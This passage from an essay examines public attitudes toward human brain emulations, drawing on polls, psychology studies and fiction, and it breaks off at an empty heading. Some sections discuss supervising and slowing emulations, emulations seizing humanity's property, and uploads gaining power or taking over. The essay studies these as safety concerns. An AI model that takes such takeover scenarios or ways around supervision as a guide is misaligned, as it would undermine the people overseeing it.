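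On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan cited the speed of emulations to challenge Hanson's hope that they would leave biological humans alone as wealthy retirees. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year, he argued, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

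Caplan's figure implies about 100 generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, a speedup of 1,000 would produce 40 generations a year and an annual risk of 18 per cent. At a speedup of 5, a generation would take five years of clock time and the annual risk would be about 0.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that danger accumulates with subjective time, which is only partly plausible. Emulations might develop new grievances and ambitions at their own pace, but seizing land or building weapons would still take clock time.

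### Whether limiting hardware would keep minds slow

An emulation needs more or better hardware to run faster, so whoever controls the hardware can limit its speed. Engineering would also limit the speed of early emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that at 100 times human speed, all the chips would have one microsecond to finish each step of the model. A single message across the network takes about that long, and adding chips would not help. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. Daniel's 38 years of preparation would require a very different kind of computer.

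Operators could also pause an emulation whenever its supervisor went home, so that it never ran unwatched. An emulation that ran eight hours a day at five times human speed would experience 40 subjective hours, which averages less than twice human speed over the full day.

The main drawback of such limits is the loss of much of what safety writers wanted emulations for. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, accepts that human supervision creates bottlenecks and reduces the speedup, but argues that supervised emulations could still make research much faster. The earlier checking rate gives an idea of the size of the loss, since one supervisor would have to spend ten hours approving a project that takes 1,000 subjective hours.

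| | Thinking | Checking | Effective speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup of 5 | 200 hours | 10 hours | 4.8 |
| Speedup of 1,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 91 |

Supervision costs a slow emulation almost nothing and a very fast one most of its speed, though 91 would still be an enormous gain.

A hardware limit, like a limit on copies, would be easiest to enforce on the first emulations and hard to maintain if hardware became cheap or rivals ignored it. More efficient software would also let emulations run faster on the same hardware, so regulators would have to measure subjective hours directly.

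### Less mind, or a less likeable one

People seem to see the most mind in things that move at about their own speed. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, tested this in four studies:

| Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 240 students and pedestrians | 22 familiar things, including humans, dogs, sloths, hummingbirds and rocks | The further a thing's speed seemed from human speed, the less mind they saw in it |
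| 63 students | Films of robots, toys and animated shapes, played slowly, at about human pace, or 2.5 to 8 times faster | Most mind at human pace, least in the fastest films |
| 49 students | People walking down a street at about half, normal or one and a half times the usual speed | Most mind at normal speed |
| 94 students | A purple blob eating a car while people moved around it | Most mind when the people moved at the blob's speed |

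In the blob experiment, every participant saw the blob move at the same speed, and only the people in the background sped up or slowed down. The ratings therefore depended on how fast the blob seemed compared with humans. The effect was small, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. It was larger for the walkers, though at least one attempt to reproduce that result at speeds within the normal human range has failed.

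The fast films covered the roughly fivefold speedup that early emulations might reach. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the fastest robots and shapes for automatic devices that couldn't think. If people reacted to an emulation the same way, speed would make it seem more like a machine, and its human origin would reassure them less.

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, offer a different explanation. They showed 96 students the same kind of street films and asked about bad mental traits as well as good ones. If fast walkers seemed to have less mind, they should have scored lower on both. But they scored lower than normal-speed walkers on good traits (4.12 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale) and higher on bad ones (4.46 against 3.92). Students thought them much less patient and helpful, and more scheming. This is closer to perceived threat than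 to a perceived lack of mind, since scheming means using one's mind against other people. However, the overall scores differed by only about half a point, and someone hurrying down a street may just look rude.

However, people would know Daniel mostly through his answers and would never watch him walk. The speed of an answer can raise or lower people's trust in whoever gives it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. People thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones when a human made them, but less accurate when an algorithm did, apparently because they believe prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms. A client who regarded Daniel as human might therefore think a two-second answer was careless, even though at a speedup of 1,000 he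 could have thought about it for half an hour.

Chatbots only partly fit this pattern. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues gave 240 Americans a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting to answer. People who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful than the others did, but trusted them about as much. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), however, slower replies made animated characters seem less competent and more uncomfortable to talk to. People may expect an animated character to reply at the pace of conversation, and be more willing to wait while a text chatbot works out an answer.

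Operators can choose how fast an emulation appears to be. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. In comparisons that had a winner, the same text won 57 per cent of the time if it appeared gradually and 29 per cent if it appeared all at once. An operator could release Daniel's words at a comfortable reading pace, or Daniel could slow down to talk and speed up again afterwards. He would then seem like an ordinary man on a video call, and the people talking to him could not tell that he had spent three hours on his last reply. Hiding his speed might remove the unease without making him any less powerful.

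### Polls about faster brains

The nearest polling evidence on fast minds concerns brain implants for healthy people. UPI (2016) reported on a Pew survey of 4,726 US adults, in which 69 per cent were worried about implants that would improve thinking and 34 per cent were enthusiastic (some were both). Pew Research Center (2016) found that 32 per cent would want such an implant. People in this research were especially wary of creating "superhumans".

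Pew asked again in 2021, surveying 10,260 adults according to *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022). The question described chips that would let people process information more quickly and accurately, which is fairly close to a speedup. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Pew Research Center) reports that 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13 per cent thought it would be good and 31 per cent weren't sure. Seventy-eight per cent would not want a chip themselves. Pew does not seem to have published newer figures, since *Computer chips in human brains* (2024) still cites those from 2021. The 2023 AIMS supplement similarly found support for banning AI-enhanced humans, but that result is even less specific about speed.

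Several of the 2021 answers are relevant to emulations:

- Sixty-two per cent thought chips would probably or definitely make people more productive, but only 24 per cent thought they would improve decisions. Thirty-one per cent expected worse decisions. Salamon's argument needs people to believe that more thinking time brings better judgement, and most of these respondents did not expect that from faster processing.
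- Fifty-seven per cent expected chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, which is a worry about what enhanced people's advantages would do to everyone else.
- Seventy-seven per cent favoured implants that help paralysed people move. The public may similarly be more willing to accept a dying woman's emulation at human speed, as a kind of treatment, than the same emulation at five times that speed.

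These polls are stronger evidence of dislike for speeding up minds than of fear of fast minds. Much of the opposition concerned the implants themselves. Fifty-three per cent said chips would be more acceptable if they didn't require surgery, and about half expected hackers to get into them often. Fifty-nine per cent would find them more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, but the person with the chip would control that switch, while Daniel's employer would control his. Pew's respondents were also considering a product that many people might buy, and perhaps feel pressure to buy, whereas a government might run a handful of fast emulations that nobody else could afford to match.

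People often tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but this answer concerns how quickly companies build and release new systems, so it isn't evidence of what people think about fast minds. A company could rush out an emulation that thinks at half human speed, or spend fifty years carefully developing one that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. Someone who wants the industry to slow down might object only to the rushed one.

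People who dislike fast minds wouldn't necessarily prefer AI to emulations, either. According to the 2026 memo, an emulation would need several hours to write a 2,000-word document, even on tens of thousands of chips, while a language model can write one for a few cents. If people fear being outpaced, early emulations should worry them less than the chatbots they already use.

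## Trust in human minds and in the particular people who would be emulated

People usually want a human to make decisions about human lives. This preference is the best evidence that the public might prefer emulations to machine-learning AI, despite any unease about speed and copying. But the experiments that found it compare computers with living people, usually a doctor or an officer about whom participants know nothing else. An emulation would be of a particular person and would run on computers that someone owns.

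### Who should decide about parole, surgery and missiles

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), report nine studies of such choices. In most of them, participants from the United States and Canada read about a decision that either a human or a computer would make. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job. About 240 people took part in each of these studies:

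| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The computer scored lower even when the child recovered, so participants weren't just assuming it would choose badly. The missile story described the officer as compassionate and the computer as lacking compassion, which could have biased the answers. But removing those descriptions shrank the gap only from 1.28 points to 1.12.

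Bigman and Gray think people object partly because computers seem to lack a complete mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the human committee 3.88 and 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap in acceptability. If they are right, an emulation should be more acceptable than a computer to the extent that people credit it with a mind. Other studies suggest people would credit it with plenty of intelligence but much less feeling.

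Another of the nine studies is less encouraging. Participants listened to a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice or described its emotions in an expressive one. The expressive version raised ratings of the computer's feelings from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that eeriness cancelled out the benefit. But participants still thought the computer felt very little, and nobody had described its mind to them as coming from a human. An emulation of the doctor in the surgery story might score anywhere between the doctor and the computer, and nobody appears to have tested it.

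People can also prefer a computer to a human when the computer has a better record. When a doctor and a computer both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed another team's medical experiments. But people seem to need to see the two records side by side. When Bigman and Gray's participants rated the computer alone, they rated it no higher for its 95 per cent success rate.

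### When people prefer the algorithm

In some tasks people start out trusting a computer more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same estimate and let them guess again. On average, participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards the estimate if they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 30 per cent if they believed it came from other people. The researchers got similar results when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether strangers would find each other attractive. When 52 people could choose an adviser for the weight task, 75 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant.

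Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to favour human advice, which is a reason to be wary of confident forecasts about how the public would react to emulations.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues used estimation tasks, and the human alternative was a participant with no special skill. Bigman and Gray asked about decisions involving life, death and liberty, and most of the humans in their studies were professionals. Emulations might do both kinds of work. The public may see no reason to prefer an emulated researcher to an AI for finding errors in code, but an emulated supervisor who decides whether to shut down a hospital's AI system is more like the parole committee. An emulation's human origin would therefore reassure the public most when the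 emulation holds a position of authority, where a bad emulation could do the most damage.

Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds resistance to machines that make moral decisions. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Twenty-three per cent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole, as long as it didn't make the final decision.

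Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. This is compatible with 72 per cent choosing the more successful computer, because those participants had to choose either the computer or the doctor. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 100 people could also choose a doctor who took the computer's advice. Sixty-four did so, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone. A living doctor with an AI tool would satisfy most of these people, so they would have little need for an emulated one.

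Trust also depends on how an adviser reasons. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), ran four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning readier to harm one person if that does more good overall. They also distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. An emulation might escape this distrust if the person emulated were warm and principled rather than a committed utilitarian.

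### Whose mind and whose computers

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post by a supporter of emulation, argues that sane people would trust their own emulations much more than ChatGPT. The author expects a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original and to protect that person if it became powerful. This may well be true, but a government would probably start with a handful of emulations, all of them strangers to nearly everybody. A billionaire's emulation might protect the billionaire and do nothing for other people.

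Polling on who can be trusted with AI shows a similar pattern. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calculated net trust by subtracting the share of Americans who said a group could not be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who said it could. People gave themselves +16, their families +7 and their friends +5. Every institution was below zero, although some were much closer to it than others:

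| Who would use AI | Net trust |
|---|---|
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| Schools and universities | −3 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| State and local government | −22 |
| The federal government | −28 |

These organisations are also the most likely to own a computer large enough to run an emulation. Whoever owned the computer would control the emulation, so even a person everyone trusted would be hard to trust when emulated on a distrusted company's servers. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 23 per cent of US adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, and 27 per cent trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of it. Neither question was about emulations, but an AI company that announced one would start with that level of public trust.

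Confidence in business has not obviously recovered since then. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI have become less favourable after two years of improvement, and that young adults have become more sceptical about how businesses use it. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31 per cent of respondents in the same survey did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly.

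### Who would volunteer first

Current scanning methods destroy the brain, and the first emulations may not work properly. A healthy volunteer would give up their life for a copy that might not work, so early volunteers might be unusually tolerant of risk, and might also gamble with other people's lives. A dying volunteer would give up much less, as would someone who had arranged for their brain to be preserved after death. Choosing volunteers from these groups would select less strongly for risk tolerance, although people who arrange to have their brains preserved are also unusual.

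Volunteers might also be more selfish than average. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues measured Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculated self-interest and manipulation, by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Participants then read a story about a scientist who uploads himself and rated how moral his actions were. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism approved more of what he did.

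*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports beliefs about souls from the same 1,007 Prolific users, gathered in the same round of data collection, so the two papers count as one sample, which is unusually secular. Laakasuo called it "more or less" a random sample of native English speakers in an interview for Dolan's (2021) *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, but according to the paper itself, the sample was not representative.

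The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would be associated with approval. That link disappeared when they simplified their statistical model, so they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which fitted better. They disclose the change and label the analysis exploratory. The result still needs a test on new participants, because researchers who try several traits are more likely to find one that fits by chance.

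The simple correlation between Machiavellianism and approval is only 0.18, so Machiavellianism accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in approval, although Laakasuo and colleagues call the association strong. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, 56 of every 100 people in the more approving half would also be in the more Machiavellian half, compared with 50 if there were no link. The difference would be larger among the most approving 1 per cent, who on the same assumption would, on average, be more Machiavellian than about 68 per cent of the population. If the first volunteers came from that 1 per cent, organisers would have reason to screen them carefully.

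The study supports Laakasuo's comment to Dolan that callous people approve of uploading more than average, but it is much weaker evidence for the paper's warning that such people would adopt it disproportionately. Participants judged a fictional scientist's decision and never said whether they would make it themselves. Machiavellian people may be slower to condemn anybody, in which case they would approve of the scientist's decision without wanting to upload themselves. In the story, the scientist is also offered no money, copies or power over others.

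Approval of uploading correlated more strongly (0.26) with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save several others. Myers and Everett found that people distrust utilitarian advisers, so those keenest on uploading may be slightly more likely than average to reason in a way the public distrusts. Conservatives and people who believe in an afterlife approved of uploading less, so an open call for volunteers could produce a group more secular and less conservative than the country.

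A sizeable minority of Thornton's participants said they would upload if their bodies were dying. Even if only a tiny fraction of such people meant it, organisers would have far more applicants than they could afford to scan. The character of the first emulations would then depend mainly on how the organisers chose among the applicants.

### Whether power would corrupt a good candidate

Someone can have human values without caring much about other humans. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a 2023 series on AI and ethics, gives the example of Stalin, whose desires were thoroughly human but who was a disaster for the people he ruled. The essay says that absolute power would be dangerous even in the hands of a very moral person, who might become a controlling autocrat, and that uploading is a lot more dangerous than AI. As a remedy, it proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice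 as intelligent as the cleverest upload. If that is necessary, safe AI would have to come before emulation, so emulation couldn't be a way of reaching it.

According to this argument, an emulation is a human mind, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. The argument is strongest against emulations that enhance themselves, since the essay's examples are hypothetical uploads with IQs of 1,000 and 10,000. An early emulation that thought five times as fast as a person would be much easier to control, at least while there was only one copy. The argument is therefore a better reason to forbid enhancement than to forbid running any emulation at all.

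The essay also concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample of humanity. Dictators could be cruel because power changed them, or because cruel people are better at seizing power. Organisers could avoid the second problem by choosing people who had never sought power, but if power itself makes people cruel, even the best selection process would not prevent it.

A milder version of the worry appears in *A world of competing human emulations*, an October 2025 discussion on LessWrong under the post about trusting one's own emulation. One commenter wrote that uploading carefully selected candidates seemed "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier", because power corrupts and people who reflect for long enough might conclude that they should be selfish. The commenter is probably Wei Dai, since they cite Dai's essay *Morality is Scary* as background on "my thinking".

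The commenter was comparing uploads with a plan to pause AI development, probably for decades, until philosophers understand how to do philosophy reliably, and then build an AI adviser that is extremely good at it. Somebody could find selected uploads much scarier than that plan and still prefer them to what AI companies are doing now.

The same commenter raised a political objection. Organisers might want the first emulations to be good at philosophy, so that early mistakes about values did not become permanent. But philosophical skill tends to go with atheism, so the group would contain far too many atheists, and many people would oppose it because it did not share their views. Religious voters would have a reasonable complaint even if every candidate were honest, because they would be trusting the emulations to decide what is worth wanting as well as to keep promises.

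### Many candidates, track records and courts

Elsewhere in the discussion, the post's author answered the worry that a faithful upload of a bad person would be as dangerous as a rogue AI. The author proposed emulating more than ten people once the technology had been thoroughly tested, and perhaps eventually everyone. If a few turned out to be evil, the others would band together and enforce the rules, as people do now. As an illustration, if 2 per cent of people were dangerously callous, emulating ten random people instead of one would raise the chance of including at least one such person from 2 to 18 per cent, but cut the chance of such people forming a majority from 2 per cent to about one in 80 million.

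Emulating ten people therefore protects well against one bad individual, provided that nobody in the group gets far enough ahead to ignore the rest. It protects less well against corruption by power, because the calculation assumes that the candidates' failures are independent, and all ten would be exposed to power at once. The ten could also agree to keep everyone else out.

Someone also has to choose whom to upload next. When the commenter asked why the first emulations would upload anybody else, the post's author answered that, if uploaded, they would probably try to upload a lot of "rationalists", as members of the LessWrong community often call themselves. People already worried about the organisers' choices would then have to worry about the emulations' choices too. An election or a public appointments body could make both choices, although winning an election requires ambition.

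Voters could judge a candidate for emulation by her track record. The most useful evidence would be how she had handled power, such as ruling against the government that appointed her as a judge or leaving office when her term ended. But even a spotless record would come from a life in one body, under laws and among colleagues that could stop her, so it would be better evidence about a slow emulation in a familiar job than about a fast one that supervised the world's AI systems.

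Legal accountability could replace some of those limits. *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* quotes a participant who thought that individuals who can't be held accountable should not make moral decisions. This is a single comment about robots, but it suggests that emulations might appeal more to people if courts could hold them accountable. Sytsma and Snater's participants mildly agreed that their android duplicates would be responsible for their actions, so they might not find it absurd to put an emulation on trial.

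Emulations would be harder to punish than people. If a court deleted an emulation that had taken bribes, its owner could start another from a state saved before the first bribe. That copy would have done nothing wrong, but it might take a bribe in the same circumstances. Fining the owner would make more sense, because the owner decides which states to save and run. But the public would then rely on the owner's fear of fines as well as the emulated person's conscience.

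### A billionaire, an elected leader, a scientist and a citizen

Nobody seems to have polled the public on whom to emulate. The table compares four kinds of candidate on grounds that people might consider:

| Candidate | Main attraction | Main worry | Likely owner of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology billionaire | Can pay for it and has run large projects | Already powerful, and may profit | The billionaire's own company |
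| Elected leader | Chosen by voters | Opponents' distrust, and staying on after the term ends | The government |
| Respected scientist | Expertise and a public record | Little experience of power, and unusual views | A university or an AI company |
| Citizen drawn by lot | Did not seek power | Unknown character, and easy to pressure | Whoever runs the lottery |

Without public funding, the billionaire would probably be emulated first, because running one emulation for a year would cost about $175 million to $700 million at the 2026 memo's hourly rates. Yet when CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, at least 65 per cent distrusted each of them, according to TechSpot. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 per cent, followed by Sam Altman at 31, Elon Musk at 30 and Mark Zuckerberg at 29. Common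 Dreams reports that more than two-thirds distrusted Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is known for its work on safety.

Those figures are only a little higher than the 23 per cent of adults who trusted AI itself to make ethical decisions in YouGov's poll. The questions and age groups differ, so the gap is weak evidence, but the general preference for a human may mostly disappear when the human is a technology billionaire. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) suggests that agreeing with a billionaire about the danger wouldn't make people much more likely to trust him. Many respondents accepted Musk's warnings about AI, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk.

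An elected leader would have a better claim to represent the public but might not get much more trust. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked who benefits most when the President makes AI policy. Forty-nine per cent said Big Tech and 7 per cent said ordinary consumers and families. Party loyalty would also divide opinion, and can do so quickly. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. An emulated president would be far more partisan than a software company, and people who had voted against the original might well prefer a chatbot. Voters could also remove the living president from office while the emulation kept running.

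The scientist would probably begin with more goodwill than either. Public Citizen cites polling in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI products, and Morning Consult's respondents distrusted universities much less than they distrusted AI companies or the federal government. But an expert who tests a product and publishes the results has less power than an emulated scientist who runs the laboratory. Experts also appeal to the public partly because they are independent, and an emulated scientist would lose that independence by running on a company's computers.

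Drawing a citizen by lot best addresses the suspicion that people who want power shouldn't have it. But one citizen couldn't represent a country, so organisers would need a fairly large group, and each member would need an expensive scan. Organisers would also have to let people refuse. If they drew 100 terminally ill people and 38 agreed, as in Thornton's more willing group, the group would consist of 38 people who liked the idea of being uploaded. Organisers could draw more names until the group matched the public in age, religion and party, but it would still include only people who had agreed.

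## How fiction and news present uploaded people

Few people have considered whom they would emulate first, but millions have watched or played stories about uploaded people. In these stories, the uploaded person is usually a threat to everyone else, a victim, or a customer who has bought an afterlife.

### The upload as a threat

In the film *Transcendence* (2014), anti-technology extremists shoot an AI researcher, Will Caster, with a radioactive bullet. While he is dying, his wife Evelyn and a friend copy his mind onto the hardware of an AI he had helped to build. The uploaded Will asks for an internet connection, makes a fortune on the financial markets and has Evelyn build him a data centre under a desert town. There he invents microscopic machines that heal injured people but also let him speak and act through their bodies. The government and the extremists join forces to stop him.

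The danger in *Transcendence* comes less from copying than from growth, as one uploaded mind, Will, acquires more processors, more money and eventually other people's bodies. It also comes from doubt about whether the upload is really Will. Early in the film, a scientist asks the original AI to prove that it is self-aware, and it turns the question back on him. When he later asks Will, he gets much the same answer. Evelyn finally decides that the upload really is Will and means well, but a virus destroys him and takes down the world's networks. The middle of the film is a warning about uploads and the end shows frightened people killing a benefactor, so what viewers take from it depends on which part they remember.

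The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–23) gives its uploads better reasons to be dangerous. A company abducts an engineer, Vinod Chanda, kills him by scanning his brain, and puts the upload to work without telling him what has happened. He finds out, escapes and takes revenge. Governments want to use uploads as weapons. Their speed makes them formidable, but a flaw in the process makes them decay sooner the faster they run. Chanda's story resembles the case of the mistreated programmer, in which the owners create the threat themselves.

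### The upload as a victim

In *White Christmas*, a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a technician uses speedup to torture a copy of a woman's mind. The woman has paid for the copy to run her house, but the copy believes she is the original and refuses to work. The technician speeds her up so that she lives through three weeks in an empty room while he waits a few seconds. When she still refuses, he makes her live through six months, and afterward she begs for something to do.

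Later in the episode, a police officer leaves another copy running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute, a speedup of about 526 million. At that rate, one day would last 1.4 million subjective years. A fast lawyer benefits from speed because he can use the extra time, but these copies have nothing to use it on, and someone else controls how fast they run.

qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) takes the form of an encyclopedia entry about the first human brain scan that anybody could run. The man scanned, a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo, volunteered for it and was in a good mood at the time. Most later uploads panic when they wake, so his scan becomes the standard one, and people all over the world run copies of it for dull work. Operators know what to tell each new copy to make it cooperate, and start another when it wears out. The entry discusses all this in the tone of a software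 manual. Salamon proposed working repeatedly from a saved state as a safety measure, and "Lena" describes roughly the same procedure with attention to what it would be like for Acevedo.

In the video game *SOMA* (2015), copying a person causes harm without anyone being cruel. The main character, Simon, needs a stronger diving suit, and a companion copies him into one. The new Simon then sees the old one asleep in the chair they both remember sitting down in. The player has to decide whether to switch the old Simon off or leave him to wake up alone at the bottom of the sea.

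### The upload as a customer

The comedy *Upload* (2020–25) is mostly about prices. Nathan is uploaded to a luxury virtual hotel. His girlfriend pays for his place there, so she controls his account and he has to ask her for extras. Residents who can't afford the full service live in the basement on a small monthly data allowance, and freeze when it runs out. These harms come from the company treating a dead person's mind as a subscription, and don't require any malice.

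Uploaded people are happier in some stories. In another *Black Mirror* episode, *San Junipero* (2016), two elderly women meet as their younger selves in a virtual beach town and choose to stay there together after death.

The main examples use copying, speed and distrust quite differently:

| Story | Copying as a danger | Speed as a danger | Whom the audience has reason to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
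| *Transcendence* | Minor | Part of Will's growing power | The upload, or those who attack him |
| *Pantheon* | Minor | To others and to the uploads | Companies and governments, then some uploads |
| *White Christmas* | To the copy | To the copy | The technician and the police |
| "Lena" | To the copies | Minor | Whoever runs the scan |
| *SOMA* | To the copies | None | Hardly anyone human |
| *Upload* | Minor at first | None | The company |

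In these six well-known stories, copying mostly hurts the person copied. None of them has a thousand loyal copies of one official taking over a government, the danger that most worries Shulman. Six titles can't represent a whole genre, and somebody could compile a more frightening list. But they show that a person could know a good deal of fiction about uploading and pity uploads more than fear them.

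### Who approves of uploading

People who consume a lot of science fiction disapprove of uploading less than others do, the opposite of what we might expect if stories made people fear uploads. In 2018, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues reported an American pilot study and three Finnish studies, with 952 participants in total, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* Everyone read a version of a story about a scientist who uploads himself with microscopic machines, then rated what he had done. Laakasuo's later studies also used this story.

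Participants also rated their interest in science fiction on 12 items, including "I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction". Another questionnaire measured how much they cared about purity, meaning standards of decency and sanctity such as chastity. Two of the Finnish studies also measured sexual disgust by asking participants how disgusting they found things like hearing two strangers have sex.

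The table shows the change in approval, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in each trait, with the other traits in the model held constant. I have reversed the signs for the American study because it measured disapproval.

| Participants | Interest in science fiction | Concern for purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans recruited online | +0.10 | −0.25 | Not in the model |
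| 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland | +0.24 | −0.27 | Not measured |
| 221 visitors to the same library | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| 303 Finnish students, online | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

Someone who scored 6 for interest in science fiction would approve more than someone who scored 2, by about 0.4 points in the American sample and 0.8 to 1.2 points in the Finnish ones. This fairly large difference appeared in all four studies, and few other results were as consistent. Religious Americans disapproved more even after the researchers accounted for purity, but religious Finns did not.

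The library studies also varied the story to test what people objected to. In the first study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and the destination made no detectable difference. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people condemn the transfer itself. However, with about 40 people reading each version, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference for one destination over another.

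In the second library study, the scientist swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, in case the injection had disgusted people. The researchers also varied whether his heart kept beating after his brain stopped, and whether the story described how he felt in the computer. Neither change affected approval. Most participants weren't very disgusted, and their average ratings of how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were fell below 3 out of 7 with both the needle and the capsule.

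Laakasuo and colleagues found that people more prone to sexual disgust tended to disapprove more of mind uploading. They suggest that such people dislike seeing a person treated as an object, and that uploading seems to treat the mind that way, but they did not test this explanation. Disgust at germs, which might have explained a dislike of tiny machines in the bloodstream, had no link with disapproval.

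People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, which makes sense if they saw it as a way to survive. The paper also reports that people who condemned suicide approved more, and infers that participants did not think of the scientist as killing himself. But it describes the suicide questionnaire as giving higher scores to people who accept suicide. If that description is correct, people who accepted suicide were the ones who approved more. The association also disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' other moral concerns, so it is weak evidence either way.

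Americans who enjoyed analytical thinking disapproved less of uploading. The researchers had looked for this link because uploading has visible supporters on LessWrong, but it vanished once they accounted for concern about purity. Some of the enthusiasts who write about emulation may therefore have been less squeamish than other people to begin with, though they may like to think they reasoned their way past squeamishness.

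### Why fans' approval doesn't show what stories do

In the AIMS survey, Americans who considered themselves science-fiction fans similarly tended to trust AI more and to care more about how people treat it. Fans thus seem more inclined to see an artificial mind as something that could be wronged, which is how uploads are portrayed in most of the stories above.

Neither result shows that the stories caused these attitudes. People who already like the idea of living in a computer are more likely to choose stories about it. Personality, upbringing or a job in technology could also produce both an interest in the genre and a tolerance for strange machines. In both library studies, women approved of uploading less than men, but the gap was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for interest in science fiction. Men may have absorbed more favourable ideas from the genre, or whatever puts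 some people off uploading may also put them off books about it.

The questionnaires also measure enthusiasm for a whole genre, not exposure to particular works such as *San Junipero* or *SOMA*. People who aren't fans still pick up impressions. Someone who half-watched *Transcendence*, for example, may remember only a dead man on a screen taking over a town. Frequent readers could become more relaxed about uploads while casual viewers became more frightened, and a correlation across the whole sample would not separate the two effects.

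Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether fiction changes how people react to a robot, in an experiment reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). They assigned people to read a short story about the robot, a factual leaflet or nothing before meeting it. The robot, Telenoid, is pale and humanlike, without proper arms or legs. People who had read the story found it less eerie than either of the other groups did. So fiction can make an odd machine more acceptable, at least for a few minutes.

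That experiment used only one story, about a robot that people were about to meet. A story in which the robot strangled its owner might have had the opposite effect. The experiment also measured eeriness rather than expected harm. Thornton's survey with clips of *Upload* and *SOMA* can't show what effect the clips had, because it had no control group.

The 2018 studies have a more basic limitation for a comparison with AI, because they measured whether participants thought a scientist had acted wrongly, not whether they thought the mind in the computer was dangerous. The story also left out copying, so a science-fiction fan who approved of everything in it might still have been alarmed if the scientist had made ten thousand copies of himself.

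### Whether fictional AI is any better

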